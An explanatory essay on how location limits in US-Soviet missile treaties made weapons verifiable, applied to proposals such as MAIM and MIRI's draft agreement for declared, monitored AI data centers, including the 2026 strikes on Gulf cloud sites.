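# Location limits in missile treaties as a model for declared AI data centers

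## How limits on location make weapons countable

Between 1972 and 2010 the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, signed a series of treaties on long-range nuclear missiles and the defenses meant to stop them. These treaties contained location rules, which limited where weapons could be placed or tested, as well as the numerical limits on launchers and warheads that most accounts emphasize. One rule confined missile defenses to circular areas. Others forbade moving missile silos, tied truck-mounted missiles to particular bases, or restricted missile-defense tests to named ranges. Some recent proposals on artificial intelligence (AI) call for large data centers to be remote, declared and open to inspection, partly on this precedent.

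### The weapons and the sensors

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a land-based missile with a range above 5,500 km. Its rocket burns for a few minutes, and the warheads then coast through space and fall on another continent. The *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* (SALT II) bases this threshold on the shortest distance between the northeastern edge of the mainland United States and the northwestern edge of the mainland Soviet Union.

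An ICBM needs a launcher. A silo launcher is a fixed underground tube that holds one missile. A mobile launcher is a road vehicle or railcar that carries and fires the missile, and it can move away from where the other side last saw it. A state can build an anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system to defend against ICBMs. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* (1972), or ABM Treaty, defines such a system as one that counters strategic ballistic missiles in flight, and lists the parts such systems had at the time: interceptor missiles, their launchers and radars.

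Negotiators in the 1970s mostly counted launchers rather than missiles, because a missile can be stored in any large warehouse, while a silo takes months of digging in the open. The 1991 START I treaty still reflected this difference. Under the State Department's *Treaty on the Reduction and Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms*, a new silo counts once its excavation and concrete are complete or twelve months after digging begins, whichever comes first. A new mobile launcher counts when it first leaves its factory, which is the last time an observer can be sure of finding it.

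States mostly checked compliance from outside each other's territory, using their own satellites, radars and other remote sensors, which are called national technical means. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Verification Technologies* (1990), a study for the US Congress, reproduced an official list of them: photographic satellites; aircraft with radars and optical systems; and ships and ground stations with radars and antennas for telemetry, the data that a missile transmits during a test flight. The study also quoted a Soviet general, Alexander Maksimov, who said in 1989 that pictures from space had a resolution of 0.2 to 0.3 meters, fine enough to make out every player on a soccer pitch.

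These sensors work only if the other side allows it, so the ABM Treaty barred each party from interfering with the other's national technical means or deliberately concealing things from them. Verification of the 1970s missile treaties relied almost entirely on these sensors and rules. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was the first to require extensive cooperative measures on US and Soviet territory, with inspectors at missile sites and permanent monitoring outside one assembly plant in each country.

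### Six treaties

SALT stands for Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, INF for Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces, and START for Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty.

| Treaty | Signed | What it limited | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABM Treaty | 1972 | Defenses against strategic ballistic missiles | United States withdrew in 2002 |
| SALT I Interim Agreement | 1972 | Launchers for ICBMs and submarine missiles | Five-year term ended in 1977 |
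| SALT II | 1979 | Missile launchers and heavy bombers | Never ratified |
| INF Treaty | 1987 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km (a complete ban) | Ended in 2019 |
| START I | 1991 | Deployed missiles, heavy bombers and their warheads | Expired in December 2009 |
| New START | 2010 | The same categories, at lower levels | Expired in February 2026 |

The two sides sometimes observed treaty limits that were not legally in force. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, neither side ratified SALT II, yet both honored its terms until 1986. Liang (2026), in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, reported that New START, by contrast, lapsed on February 5 without a US reply to a Russian offer to keep observing its central limits informally.

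None of the six is now in force. The American, Russian and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026 and promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, but the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) found no negotiations under way. Treaties with serious checking were never the norm. In *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, Wan, Tefera and colleagues reviewed 128 arms control agreements signed between 1817 and 2021 and found that nearly 40 percent had no oversight.

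### From a count to a sighting

To verify a treaty that limits only the number of weapons, each side has to estimate the other's whole force, including any weapons it has failed to detect.

This was a difficulty even for silos, the easy case. When the State Department (1972) sent the first two treaties to President Nixon, it reported that the United States had exactly 1,054 operational ICBM launchers. Its figure for the Soviet Union was an estimate of about 1,618, including launchers still under construction. Mobile launchers were harder to count than fixed silos. *Verifying START*, an Arms Control Association paper that predates the signing of START I, acknowledged this but concluded that the treaty's other provisions would make up for it. The Congressional Research Service adds that the United States did not know how many mobile missiles the Soviet Union had built before START I took effect,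 and worried that some might be hidden and uncounted.

The Moscow Treaty of 2002 was the purest case of a bare cap. The United States and Russia each promised to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on the last day of 2012. They agreed on no definition of a deployed warhead and no means of checking, so each side declared its own number and neither could confirm the other's.

A location rule simplifies the observer's task, because a launcher outside the permitted areas is a breach even if the state has fewer launchers than its quota. The ABM Treaty treated the two kinds of breach separately, requiring each side to destroy or dismantle components over the permitted numbers and also components outside the permitted areas.

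Some arithmetic shows how much this helps. Suppose that a state hides ten mobile launchers outside the permitted area, and that each has a 10 percent chance of being seen in a given year, independently of the others. Any one launcher escapes notice with probability 0.9, so all ten escape with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. The chance that the other side sees at least one is therefore

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65,

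or 65 percent. Over two years it rises to 88 percent. The chance of seeing all ten in one year is 0.1¹⁰, which is one in ten billion, and even the chance of seeing five or more is only about one in 600.

Without the location rule, a treaty might allow 200 mobile launchers anywhere in the country. If the state had 210, any launcher photographed could be one of the legal 200. To prove a breach from sightings alone, the observer would have to find 201 launchers and show that they were all different vehicles, but with a 10 percent chance of spotting each one, it should expect to see only 21.

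The example rests on assumptions that a real cheater would try to undermine. The most fragile is that the observer's chance of spotting one launcher is independent of the chance of spotting the others. If all ten share one tunnel, or one method of camouflage that either works or fails, the observer will tend to find all of them or none, and the chance of detection drops from 65 percent back toward 10. The example also assumes that the observer can tell a launcher from a decoy or an ordinary heavy truck, and that the launcher has no lawful reason to be where it is. The last assumption did not always hold under START I, which let mobile missiles leave their bases for dispersal exercises, so an analyst had to compare a sighting with the notices that the other side had sent.

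The 10 percent figure is hypothetical. The Office of Technology Assessment judged that nobody could produce objective figures for how likely a set of monitoring measures was to catch a given violation. It made an exception for random sampling at declared sites, where the odds can be calculated from the number of missiles and the number of inspections. The 65 percent figure therefore illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate of how well any country's satellites would perform.

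Hiding may also be harder than the example implies. Ten launchers in the woods need crews, maintenance, storage and communications, and none of this can come from a base that inspectors visit. The Office of Technology Assessment argued that inspecting known sites could force cheaters to build a second, secret infrastructure elsewhere, which satellites might then find. It also pointed out that a cheater does not know which sensors are watching. A state that would accept a known risk of one in ten may be less comfortable with a risk it cannot calculate.

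One sighting does not show how large the breach is. In the example, the expected number of sightings is one a year, and a single photograph is about as consistent with two hidden launchers as with twenty. The size of the breach matters because the usual American standard for a treaty, as the Congressional Research Service describes it, was the ability to detect militarily significant violations in time to respond. A photograph of one launcher in the wrong place establishes that something is wrong, but deciding whether it is significant requires other intelligence and, in the end, political judgment.

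### Four purposes of a location rule

The location rules in missile treaties had four purposes, one of which was to make weapons easier to count. A single rule could serve more than one purpose.

The simplest way to make weapons easier to count was to stop them from being moved. SALT II barred both sides from building new fixed ICBM launchers and from relocating old ones. A map of silos made from one year's photographs would therefore still be accurate the next year, and new digging would be a sign of a possible violation. The Congressional Research Service calls the requirement that restricted forces stay in specified places a "collateral constraint", meaning a term that exists mainly to help the other side check the main limits.

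Location can also limit what a weapon can do. The clearest case is radars that give early warning of a missile attack. Both countries wanted to keep building them, but a powerful radar deep inside a country could also guide interceptors to defend the cities around it. The ABM Treaty allowed new early-warning radars only along the edge of a country's territory, facing outward. The State Department explained that this would minimize how much they could help defend points in the interior.

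Some rules were meant to delay breakout, a rapid and open move past a treaty's limits using equipment prepared beforehand. Spare missiles are the obvious equipment for this, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected START I to leave the production and storage of silo-based ICBMs unlimited. SALT II had addressed a similar danger by barring each side from storing more ICBMs at launch sites than normal deployment required, and from developing systems to reload launchers quickly. A spare missile kept several hundred kilometers from the nearest silo could still be used for breakout, but moving it takes time and creates traffic that the other side may notice.

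Other rules separated allowed items from banned ones, or from items under a different limit. START I let the United States count some of its Minuteman III missiles as carrying fewer warheads than others. The two versions would be hard to tell apart from orbit, so the treaty forbade deploying them at the same base. If an inspector then found a missile with too many warheads at a base for the reduced version, the United States could not claim that it belonged to the other group. The ABM Treaty similarly exempted missile-defense interceptors under test from its main limits, but only at agreed test ranges and with no more than 15 launchers.

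### AI chips, data centers and models

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers. Training sets those numbers. Processors run examples or tasks through the model, measure how far the results fall short, adjust the numbers slightly and repeat this an enormous number of times. The work divides well among many processors, so developers buy AI chips, which are processors specialized for this arithmetic, and wire thousands of them together in data centers, buildings that supply the electricity and cooling. Compute means the processing capacity of these chips, or the amount of calculation done with them. Analysts often measure a stock of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the capacity of an Nvidia H100 processor. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need up to about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling. A frontier training run is the computation that produces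 or substantially improves one of the most capable models. Most proposals for location rules on AI focus on these runs.

Running a finished model, which engineers call inference, means applying the numbers fixed during training to a new question or task. It uses much the same hardware as training. One copy of a model may need only a single server or a few, although serving millions of users at once still takes whole data centers. Unlike a missile, the model's file can also be sent over a network to another building or country. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) focuses mainly on rules for AI development that uses very large numbers of specialized chips, because verification appeared relatively tractable there. A limit on where large data centers may stand is also most effective at constraining that kind of development, and does much less to constrain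 what someone later does with a copy of the model.

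## Proposals for remote and declared AI data centers

Two 2025 proposals differ on where large AI data centers should be. In March, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang urged states to build them far from cities. In November, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt work toward superintelligence, published a draft agreement. Under it, states would declare nearly all their AI chips and admit inspectors, but could leave large data centers where they are.

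### Remote sites as part of a threat

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang at the time ran the data company Scale AI. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, concerns AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain. They expect that no great power would let a rival build such a system unopposed, because the rival might use it to dominate all other states, or might lose control of it, which would endanger everyone. Each power would therefore threaten to wreck the other's project. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

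Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on preemption. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that a rival would disable an AI project before it succeeds, and that this threat can deter even if nobody could prove who was responsible. According to MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), the plan would have states escalate from covert sabotage to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centers, and finally to wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI.

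The advice on where to build data centers is meant for physical attacks. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the superpowers kept missile silos away from large cities during the Cold War so that a strike on the silos would not also hit the cities. They call this "city avoidance" and recommend it for data centers. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Arnold, 2025) summarizes the proposal as placing data centers in rural areas, where a rival could hit them without killing civilians. No treaty imposed the Cold War practice. None of the six missile treaties set a minimum distance from a city, and the ABM Treaty expressly let each side place interceptors around its capital.

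The three authors also want rivals to be able to inspect each other's data centers. AI systems might do some of the inspecting by reading a project's code and reporting only whether it complied, which would reveal less than a visit by foreign engineers. The plan also includes understandings against hardening sites, or protecting them from attack. The authors cite the ABM Treaty, which kept each side exposed to the other's missiles by limiting defenses. Hendrycks and Khoja more narrowly ask states to avoid hardening that a rival could see as a drastic escalation.

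This package aims to spare civilians if an attack comes and to let rivals see what AI projects exist and what they are doing. Distance from cities serves the first aim directly, since fewer people live near the target, but does much less for the second. A data center with 100,000 chips is about as conspicuous in a suburb as on a prairie, and in either place a satellite photograph shows buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, but not whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions. An isolated site may be a little easier to interpret, because nothing else nearby would use a new power line.

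A remoteness rule also does not narrow the search for secret sites. The location rules that helped observers monitor missiles confined them to a small part of the map, but a ban on data centers near cities would leave most of the map open. A secret data center deep in the countryside would be in a permitted place. Observers would have to rely on declarations and inspections, which would work equally well in a suburb.

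Remoteness also gives an attacker one less reason to hold back, because it can expect to kill fewer civilians. This partly helps MAIM, since a threat is more believable when carrying it out would kill fewer people. But it means asking a government to put its most valuable computers where a rival would find it easier to bomb them, and few would agree unless the rival did the same.

### Consolidation without remoteness

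*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the MIRI draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), starts from a ban on large training runs. A coalition led by the United States and China would prohibit training that uses more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps used to measure the size of a training run, and would supervise runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. This ceiling is low, since by the paper's figures DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train.

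To enforce the ceiling, the coalition has to know where the chips are. Any group of connected chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents would therefore have to be in a declared and monitored facility, where inspectors would at first have continuous physical access. The number 16 comes from the training limits, as MIRI's notes on If Anyone Builds It, the companion website to a 2025 book, explain. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ low-precision operations per second. Sixteen of them working at half that rate perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ per second, so they need

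10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 630,000 seconds,

or about a week, to reach the supervised range, and about two years to reach the prohibited one. The owner of the largest legal undeclared cluster could thus do some training that ought to be supervised, but would need great patience to do any that the agreement bans. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists.

Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, with monitors watching what the chips do. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a bigger facility and use them over a network, as cloud customers already do. According to MIRI's notes, gathering the chips this way is the only feasible option at present short of destroying them, because today's chips lack the security features needed to monitor them reliably from afar. Developing such features might take two to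 five years. Gathering the chips would also make it easier to destroy them if a state kept violating the agreement.

The notes also discuss a staged schedule in which states would declare sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days, those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty, and smaller ones later. But this would give a state intending to cheat more time to hide its chips.

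This proposal is closer than the other to how the missile treaties worked. A cluster of 17 H100s outside a declared facility would be a breach regardless of its use, just as a launcher outside its permitted area was.

MIRI's notes give two reasons for not requiring data centers to be remote. First, if a state violated the treaty, the other parties could probably shut down its data centers "without much collateral damage". Second, modern data centers are already routinely located near cities.

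### Where the largest sites are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of large AI data centers from satellite images, building permits and knowledge of how companies construct them. In November 2026 it covered 96 sites with a combined 15.1 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. These were the five largest by that measure:

| Site | Computing power (megawatts) | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
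| Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | Small town about 20 km west of South Bend |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946 | Memphis, a city of more than 600,000 people |
| OpenAI Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | Abilene, a city of more than 120,000 |
| Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | 636 | Fayetteville, about 35 km south of central Atlanta |
| DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia | 473 | Johor Bahru, across a narrow strait from Singapore |

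The distances are measured in straight lines between town centers, so they do not show how far the nearest house is from the fence. Even so, MIRI is right about the facts. Colossus 2, which has the most chips of any site on Epoch's list (about 1.1 million H100-equivalents), is in a big city. Google's site at Pryor, Oklahoma, about 60 km from Tulsa, is more isolated than any site in the table, but it is also beside a town.

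Builders had commercial reasons for these choices. Epoch notes that many new sites cluster near major power infrastructure and fiber networks in the American Midwest and South. A site that draws a gigawatt needs a large area of buildable land and either heavy transmission lines or its own power plant. It also needs construction crews and technicians who live nearby. Land is cheaper away from cities, but workers are scarcer there, which helps explain why builders often choose the edge of a modest town.

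Ordinary cloud computing is also tied to populated places by the need to keep data centers close together. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), divides each of its regions into at least three "availability zones", groups of data centers that can take over from one another. *Iran’s revenge* (Chan, 2026) reported that AWS keeps the zones of a region within 100 km of each other so that data passes between them quickly. Distance from customers matters less for training, because nobody is waiting for answers from a model still in training. A remoteness rule would therefore burden sites that only train models the least. Epoch's definition of an AI data center does not distinguish these sites from others, and the same buildings may train models one month and serve customers the next.

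The current locations of data centers are a good reason not to make existing sites move, but a weak reason to reject a distance rule for new ones. A treaty could leave today's data centers in place, much as SALT II did with existing silos, and set a minimum distance for those built later. If capacity keeps growing quickly, the rule would soon cover most of it.

Such a treaty would have to define "remote." The blast of a conventional warhead mostly endangers people within several hundred meters, so a buffer of two or three kilometers might be enough, even allowing for weapons that miss, and might not much change how companies choose land. A nuclear weapon endangers people tens of kilometers away, and fallout travels further. A buffer large enough to protect people from a nuclear strike would rule out most of the sites in the table.

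### The 2026 strikes on Gulf data centers

MIRI's other reason is that other states could shut a data center down without much collateral damage. The first days of the US-Israeli war on Iran, in March 2026, provided a rough test of this. Iranian drones "directly struck" two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), according to the company's statement in Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026), and a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that this was believed to be the first deliberate air attack on data centers.

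AWS reported structural damage, disrupted power, and water damage from firefighting. A Reuters report in Tuoi Tre News, *Amazon cloud unit's data centers in UAE, Bahrain damaged in drone strikes*, adds that the authorities cut power to a whole cluster of the company's UAE data centers because of a fire. The outages disrupted the ride-hailing service Careem, the payment apps Alaan and Hubpay, and banks including Emirates NBD and Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank, according to EMARKETER's *Drone attacks on Middle East AWS facilities disrupt UAE digital services, fintechs*.

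Chan called the disruption localized and limited compared with earlier AWS failures, in which faulty software caused outages around the world. But in September AWS announced that it could not recover data stored only in one of its three UAE zones, and *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) described the Bahrain region as effectively offline. By then most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still reach. The March drones may not have caused all the damage in Bahrain, because Iran claimed another attack there in July, with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026).

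The civilian harm in these reports came from lost services, and distance from cities would not have reduced it. If the same buildings had stood 100 km out in the desert, the payment apps would still have failed. Placing data centers away from cities protects their neighbors but not their users, who are far more numerous and may live in another country. Spare capacity and backups in other places protect those users.

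MIRI's first reason is therefore strong for neighbors but weaker for users. Its plan could make matters worse for users, because moving small clusters into large facilities would make more customers dependent on each potential target. The draft discourages placing AI chips in the same facility as unrelated ordinary processors, because mixed facilities are harder to verify. This separation would also help users by keeping, for example, a bank's ordinary servers out of a building that a rival might want to disable. However, MIRI's notes treat it as optional, given how often companies now mix the two.

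These were commercial cloud sites attacked in a conventional war, whereas an attack under MAIM would target a project to train a dangerous model. The attacker would still have to know which building housed the project. Iran's Fars News Agency claimed that the strike in Bahrain was meant to identify the role of such centers in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, by two analysts at the British defense institute RUSI, judged it highly unlikely that Iran knew whether American or Israeli forces were using the buildings it hit. Cloud companies do not publish their client lists or where each client's work runs, and that work can move between regions.

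This also matters legally. The RUSI analysts explain that an attacker may lawfully strike a site with both military and civilian uses only if, among other conditions, the military benefit outweighs the harm to civilians, including harm from outages. An attacker who does not know what a site is doing cannot weigh the two. Here legibility would protect civilians more than remoteness would, because a state that wanted to stop one training project could strike a declared training site and spare the sites that banks rely on. Legibility would not restrain an attacker who wanted to cause outages, and the analysts list disruption among Iran's plausible motives.

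The strikes also make it harder to argue for leaving sites unhardened. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Kahn quotes, pointed out that an attacker can take a data center offline by destroying some of its chillers, the cooling machines that usually stand outside. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suggested that companies building in the Middle East might need missile defenses. A Gulf state could want these only to protect against Iran, but they would also weaken the threat MAIM depends on. Burial is a less likely response because, as Hendrycks and Khoja note, frontier data centers are too large and give off too much heat to be put underground easily.

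### Whether rivals could see enough

Critics of MAIM have focused on what rivals could observe. Arnold argues that chips and data centers are poor proxies for progress toward superintelligence, because better algorithms can matter as much as more hardware. He cites DeepSeek-R1, which cost much less than comparable American models and surprised senior officials in Washington. The United States might also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a race to superintelligence, and attack. Arnold adds that a breakthrough could come faster than intelligence agencies can interpret it, that the work is spread over many laboratories and sites, and that spying to monitor a rival's project looks much like spying to steal it.

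MIRI raised a different difficulty in its essay on MAIM. Hendrycks has proposed a red line at the point where thousands of AI systems conduct AI research with no human involvement. Laboratories approach that point gradually, and a foreign government would struggle to tell when one had crossed it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand inspections. MIRI calls this circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to make the threat. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney similarly contrast MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the attack that triggers a response is unmistakable.

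Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections, automated research takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. But an ambiguous threshold is tolerable when the event itself is obvious, as a grid failure would be, and automated research inside a data center may look from outside exactly like the building's ordinary work.

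Hendrycks and Khoja's better reply is that poor visibility endangers any race to superintelligence, whether or not anyone adopts MAIM, and that deterrence can begin with espionage and develop into agreed inspection. This answers MIRI's circularity objection if spies can already see enough to make the first threats credible. Hendrycks and Khoja think spies can, because security at most AI laboratories is lax. The plan therefore depends on a weakness that the laboratories have strong reasons to fix. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) describes the requirement as security strong enough to keep the technology from non-state groups but weak enough for rival states to watch and sabotage the work.

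MIRI suggests setting the limit much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. A rival can observe a concentration of chips far more easily than it can judge what a model can do, and a rule about such concentrations would resemble the location rules in missile treaties. However, states would have to give up some useful AI along with the dangerous kind.

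*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that once AI projects are secure enough to resist cyberattacks and covert interference, missile strikes would be the only threat of sabotage left, and that this would be dangerously unstable. A data center's distance from the nearest city would also matter most in that situation.

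## The ABM Treaty's defended areas

A distance rule can keep two sites away from each other, as well as keeping a site away from a city. The ABM Treaty let each side defend two small areas against missiles, but required the areas to be far enough apart that their defenses could not work together.

The treaty's purpose was to leave both countries open to attack. If one side could shoot down most incoming missiles, the other could no longer count on retaliating and would probably build more missiles to get through. In Article I, each side therefore promised not to defend its national territory, or any single region except as Article III allowed. Each also promised not to "provide a base for such a defense" of its territory, which extended the ban to preparations.

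### Two circles on the map

Article III of the 1972 treaty, in the text published by the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library, banned all ABM deployment except in two circular areas, each with a radius of 150 km. One was centered on the national capital, and the other contained ICBM silos. In each area, a side could have up to 100 launchers and up to 100 interceptor missiles at launch sites. The treaty set no limit on interceptors in factories or warehouses.

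The rules for radars were more elaborate. ABM radars find incoming warheads, track them and guide interceptors toward them. The most capable were phased arrays, which steer their beams electronically, so they can follow many objects at once. Around the capital, the treaty confined ABM radars to at most six circular complexes, each no more than 3 km across. Around the silos, it limited the radars themselves, allowing each side two large phased arrays, comparable to those it already had or was building in such an area in 1972, and up to 18 smaller radars.

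The negotiators defined "smaller" by what they called a radar's potential, its average power in watts multiplied by its antenna area in square meters. The Federation of American Scientists' *Agreed Statements, Common Understandings, and Unilateral Statements* (1972) records that they set the potential of the smaller of the two large radars at three million. Each of the 18 other radars had to have a lower potential. A radar with an antenna of 100 square meters would reach the limit at an average power of 30 kilowatts.

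The agreed statements also required the centers of a country's two areas to be at least 1,300 km apart. The American delegation announced that its silo area would be centered on the missile fields at Grand Forks, North Dakota, which are about 1,900 km from Washington.

Each area covered

π × 150² ≈ 70,700 square km.

The United States covers about 9.8 million square km, and the Soviet Union covered about 22.4 million. One defended area therefore took up about 0.7 percent of American territory or 0.3 percent of Soviet territory.

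These percentages describe where interceptors could be placed, but a long-range interceptor can protect places several hundred kilometers from its launcher. If the two circles had been side by side, a country could have used all 200 interceptors and both sets of radars to defend one large region. With the centers 1,300 km apart, the nearest edges were 1,000 km apart, so each area would have had to defend against most attacks without the other's help.

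The numerical limits alone ruled out an effective national defense in 1972. Even if they never missed, 200 American interceptors could have stopped only about one in eight missiles from the roughly 1,600 Soviet ICBM launchers of that year. The location rules mainly restricted what a country could do later. Without them, a state could have spread its 200 launchers across the country in 20 groups of ten and given each group a large radar. It could then have broken out of the treaty by adding interceptors, which a factory can produce quickly, to radars that had taken years to build. FAS's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* likewise describes the permitted areas as so restricted and so located that they could not "become the basis for developing" a nationwide defense.

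Article V prevented an obvious evasion of the circles by banning ABM systems based at sea, in the air, in space or on land vehicles. The American delegation took this to mean that all ABM launchers and radars had to be permanent and fixed, and the Soviet delegation agreed in April 1972. Without this rule, a country could have kept a truck-mounted interceptor legally inside a circle and driven it elsewhere when it chose.

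### One area each

Neither country wanted both of its areas. According to the National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972*, the Soviet Union was building defenses around Moscow and had no interest in defending a missile field. The United States was building at Grand Forks, and Congress had little interest in paying for a site at Washington. Negotiators discussed deferring the unbuilt sites before the treaty was signed.

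Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a Protocol on July 3, 1974, that allowed each country one area at a time. President Ford told the Senate that the new limit was consistent with current deployment (Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, 1974). Both countries gave up only things they had not built, but the Protocol, which took effect in 1976, halved the number of interceptors each could legally deploy. With only one area in use, neither country could pool interceptors between areas.

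Each country could move its defenses once, the United States from Grand Forks to Washington and the Soviet Union from Moscow to a missile field. According to NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear risks, a country could do this only in a year when the two sides were due to review the treaty. The first such year began on October 3, 1977, and the others followed every five years. The country had to give notice before starting construction, and it had to dismantle or destroy the old system.

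These conditions made it easy to tell a move from an expansion. ABM construction in a second area, which satellites could detect, was a breach if the country building there had given no notice or had already used its one switch. Neither country ever used its right to switch.

### What the two countries built

In *SMDC History*, US Army historian Lang (2017) describes the American system, Safeguard, which had two huge radars on the North Dakota plains. One detected missiles at long range, and the other tracked warheads as they came down and guided the interceptors. Safeguard had 100 interceptors, the most the treaty allowed. Thirty were Spartan missiles, meant to destroy warheads above the atmosphere, and 70 were Sprints, meant to destroy any that got through.

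Safeguard became fully operational on September 28, 1975, the same day the House Appropriations Committee recommended shutting it down. Both houses of Congress had voted to do so by November, and the system's mission ended on February 10, 1976. The system would have been hard to justify anyway, since the Soviet Union could aim more than 100 warheads at the missile field.

The U.S. Army Center of Military History's *Department of the Army Historical Summary, FY 1976* (1977) records that the Army removed all the missiles within months but kept the long-range radar for early warning. Keeping the radar was legal because it stood near the Canadian border and faced north.

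In July 2022 the North Dakota Governor's Office (2022) announced that the company Bitzero would buy the pyramid complex and turn it into a data center. *Bitzero Nekoma*, an entry in the industry directory Data Center Map, lists the site as operating at 2.5 megawatts, with the potential to reach 300.

The Moscow system has lasted much longer. The Soviet Union began building it in 1962 or 1963 and planned eight complexes of 16 interceptors each, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *History of Russia's Anti-ballistic Missile (ABM) System* (2002). The planned total of 128 interceptors was more than the treaty later allowed. But construction slowed in 1968, and the Soviet Union had finished only four complexes with 64 interceptors by 1970, so it had nothing to dismantle when it signed.

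A replacement system entered service in 1995. *Early warning*, an online inventory of Russian strategic defenses, lists 68 short-range interceptors and, originally, 32 long-range ones, for a total of 100. *Missile Defense In Russia* reports 16 long-range interceptors, which were out of service by about 2006. The 68 short-range interceptors were still deployed at five sites around Moscow in 2026. Russia's system therefore remains within the ABM Treaty's limits, although the treaty ended in 2002.

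### The radar near Krasnoyarsk

The most serious dispute over the treaty concerned a radar outside both kinds of defended area. It violated Article VI, which required new early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outward, so that they would be of little use for defending the interior.

By the late 1970s the Soviet Union wanted to close a gap in its early-warning network to the northeast, the direction from which American submarines in the Pacific could attack. In September 1979 the government approved a plan for a series of large phased-array radars, including one at Yeniseysk, north of Krasnoyarsk in Siberia (Podvig 2002, *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*). Radars of this type had a transmitting antenna of 30 by 40 meters. With an antenna that large, an average power of only 2.5 kilowatts gives a potential, the product of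 power and antenna area, of three million watt-square meters.

The Soviet Union seems to have chosen an illegal site to save money. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), draws on a book by two former Soviet arms control experts, Aleksandr Savelyev and Nikolay Detinov. A legal site in the far north, such as Norilsk, had brutal weather and no infrastructure to support construction. After much internal debate, the defense minister, Dmitri Ustinov, and the General Staff chose the cheaper site inland. Their cover story was that the radar would track satellites.

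An American satellite detected the radar in July 1983. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site* reported that it had been under construction for several years by then, and attributed the late detection to cloud and the long Siberian night. Other reports described the building as 30 stories high. If a structure that size could go unnoticed for years, satellites were a less reliable check on even large fixed objects than the treaty's negotiators had probably hoped.

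Once the Americans had seen the radar, though, its location was strong evidence of a violation. A press report in the CIA's files, *Siberian Radar Facility Called Most Serious ABM Violation*, put it more than 450 miles (720 km) from the nearest border, with Mongolia. The radar faced northeast, across Siberia.

American officials disagreed about what the radar was for. The Defense Department stressed that it could become part of a nationwide missile defense, and Richard Perle, an assistant secretary, called such radars the foundation of any territorial defense. CIA officials said that it could provide early warning of an American attack, according to The New York Times' *C.I.A. Says New Radar in Siberia Is 'Potentially Quite Vulnerable'* (1986). The radar violated the treaty whichever view was right. Article VI prohibited an early-warning radar in that position, and Article III prohibited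 a radar for guiding interceptors outside the permitted areas.

The radar could be legal only under an exemption in the agreed statements, which let either side put large phased-array radars anywhere if they were for tracking objects in space. Soviet officials claimed for years that this was the radar's purpose. The claim was partly true, since Podvig writes that the radar would certainly have tracked satellites. But it was the same type as the early-warning radars at Pechora and Gabala, and he concludes that it should have counted as an early-warning radar. The exemption was the weakest part of the rule because it depended on a radar's purpose, which a satellite could not photograph.

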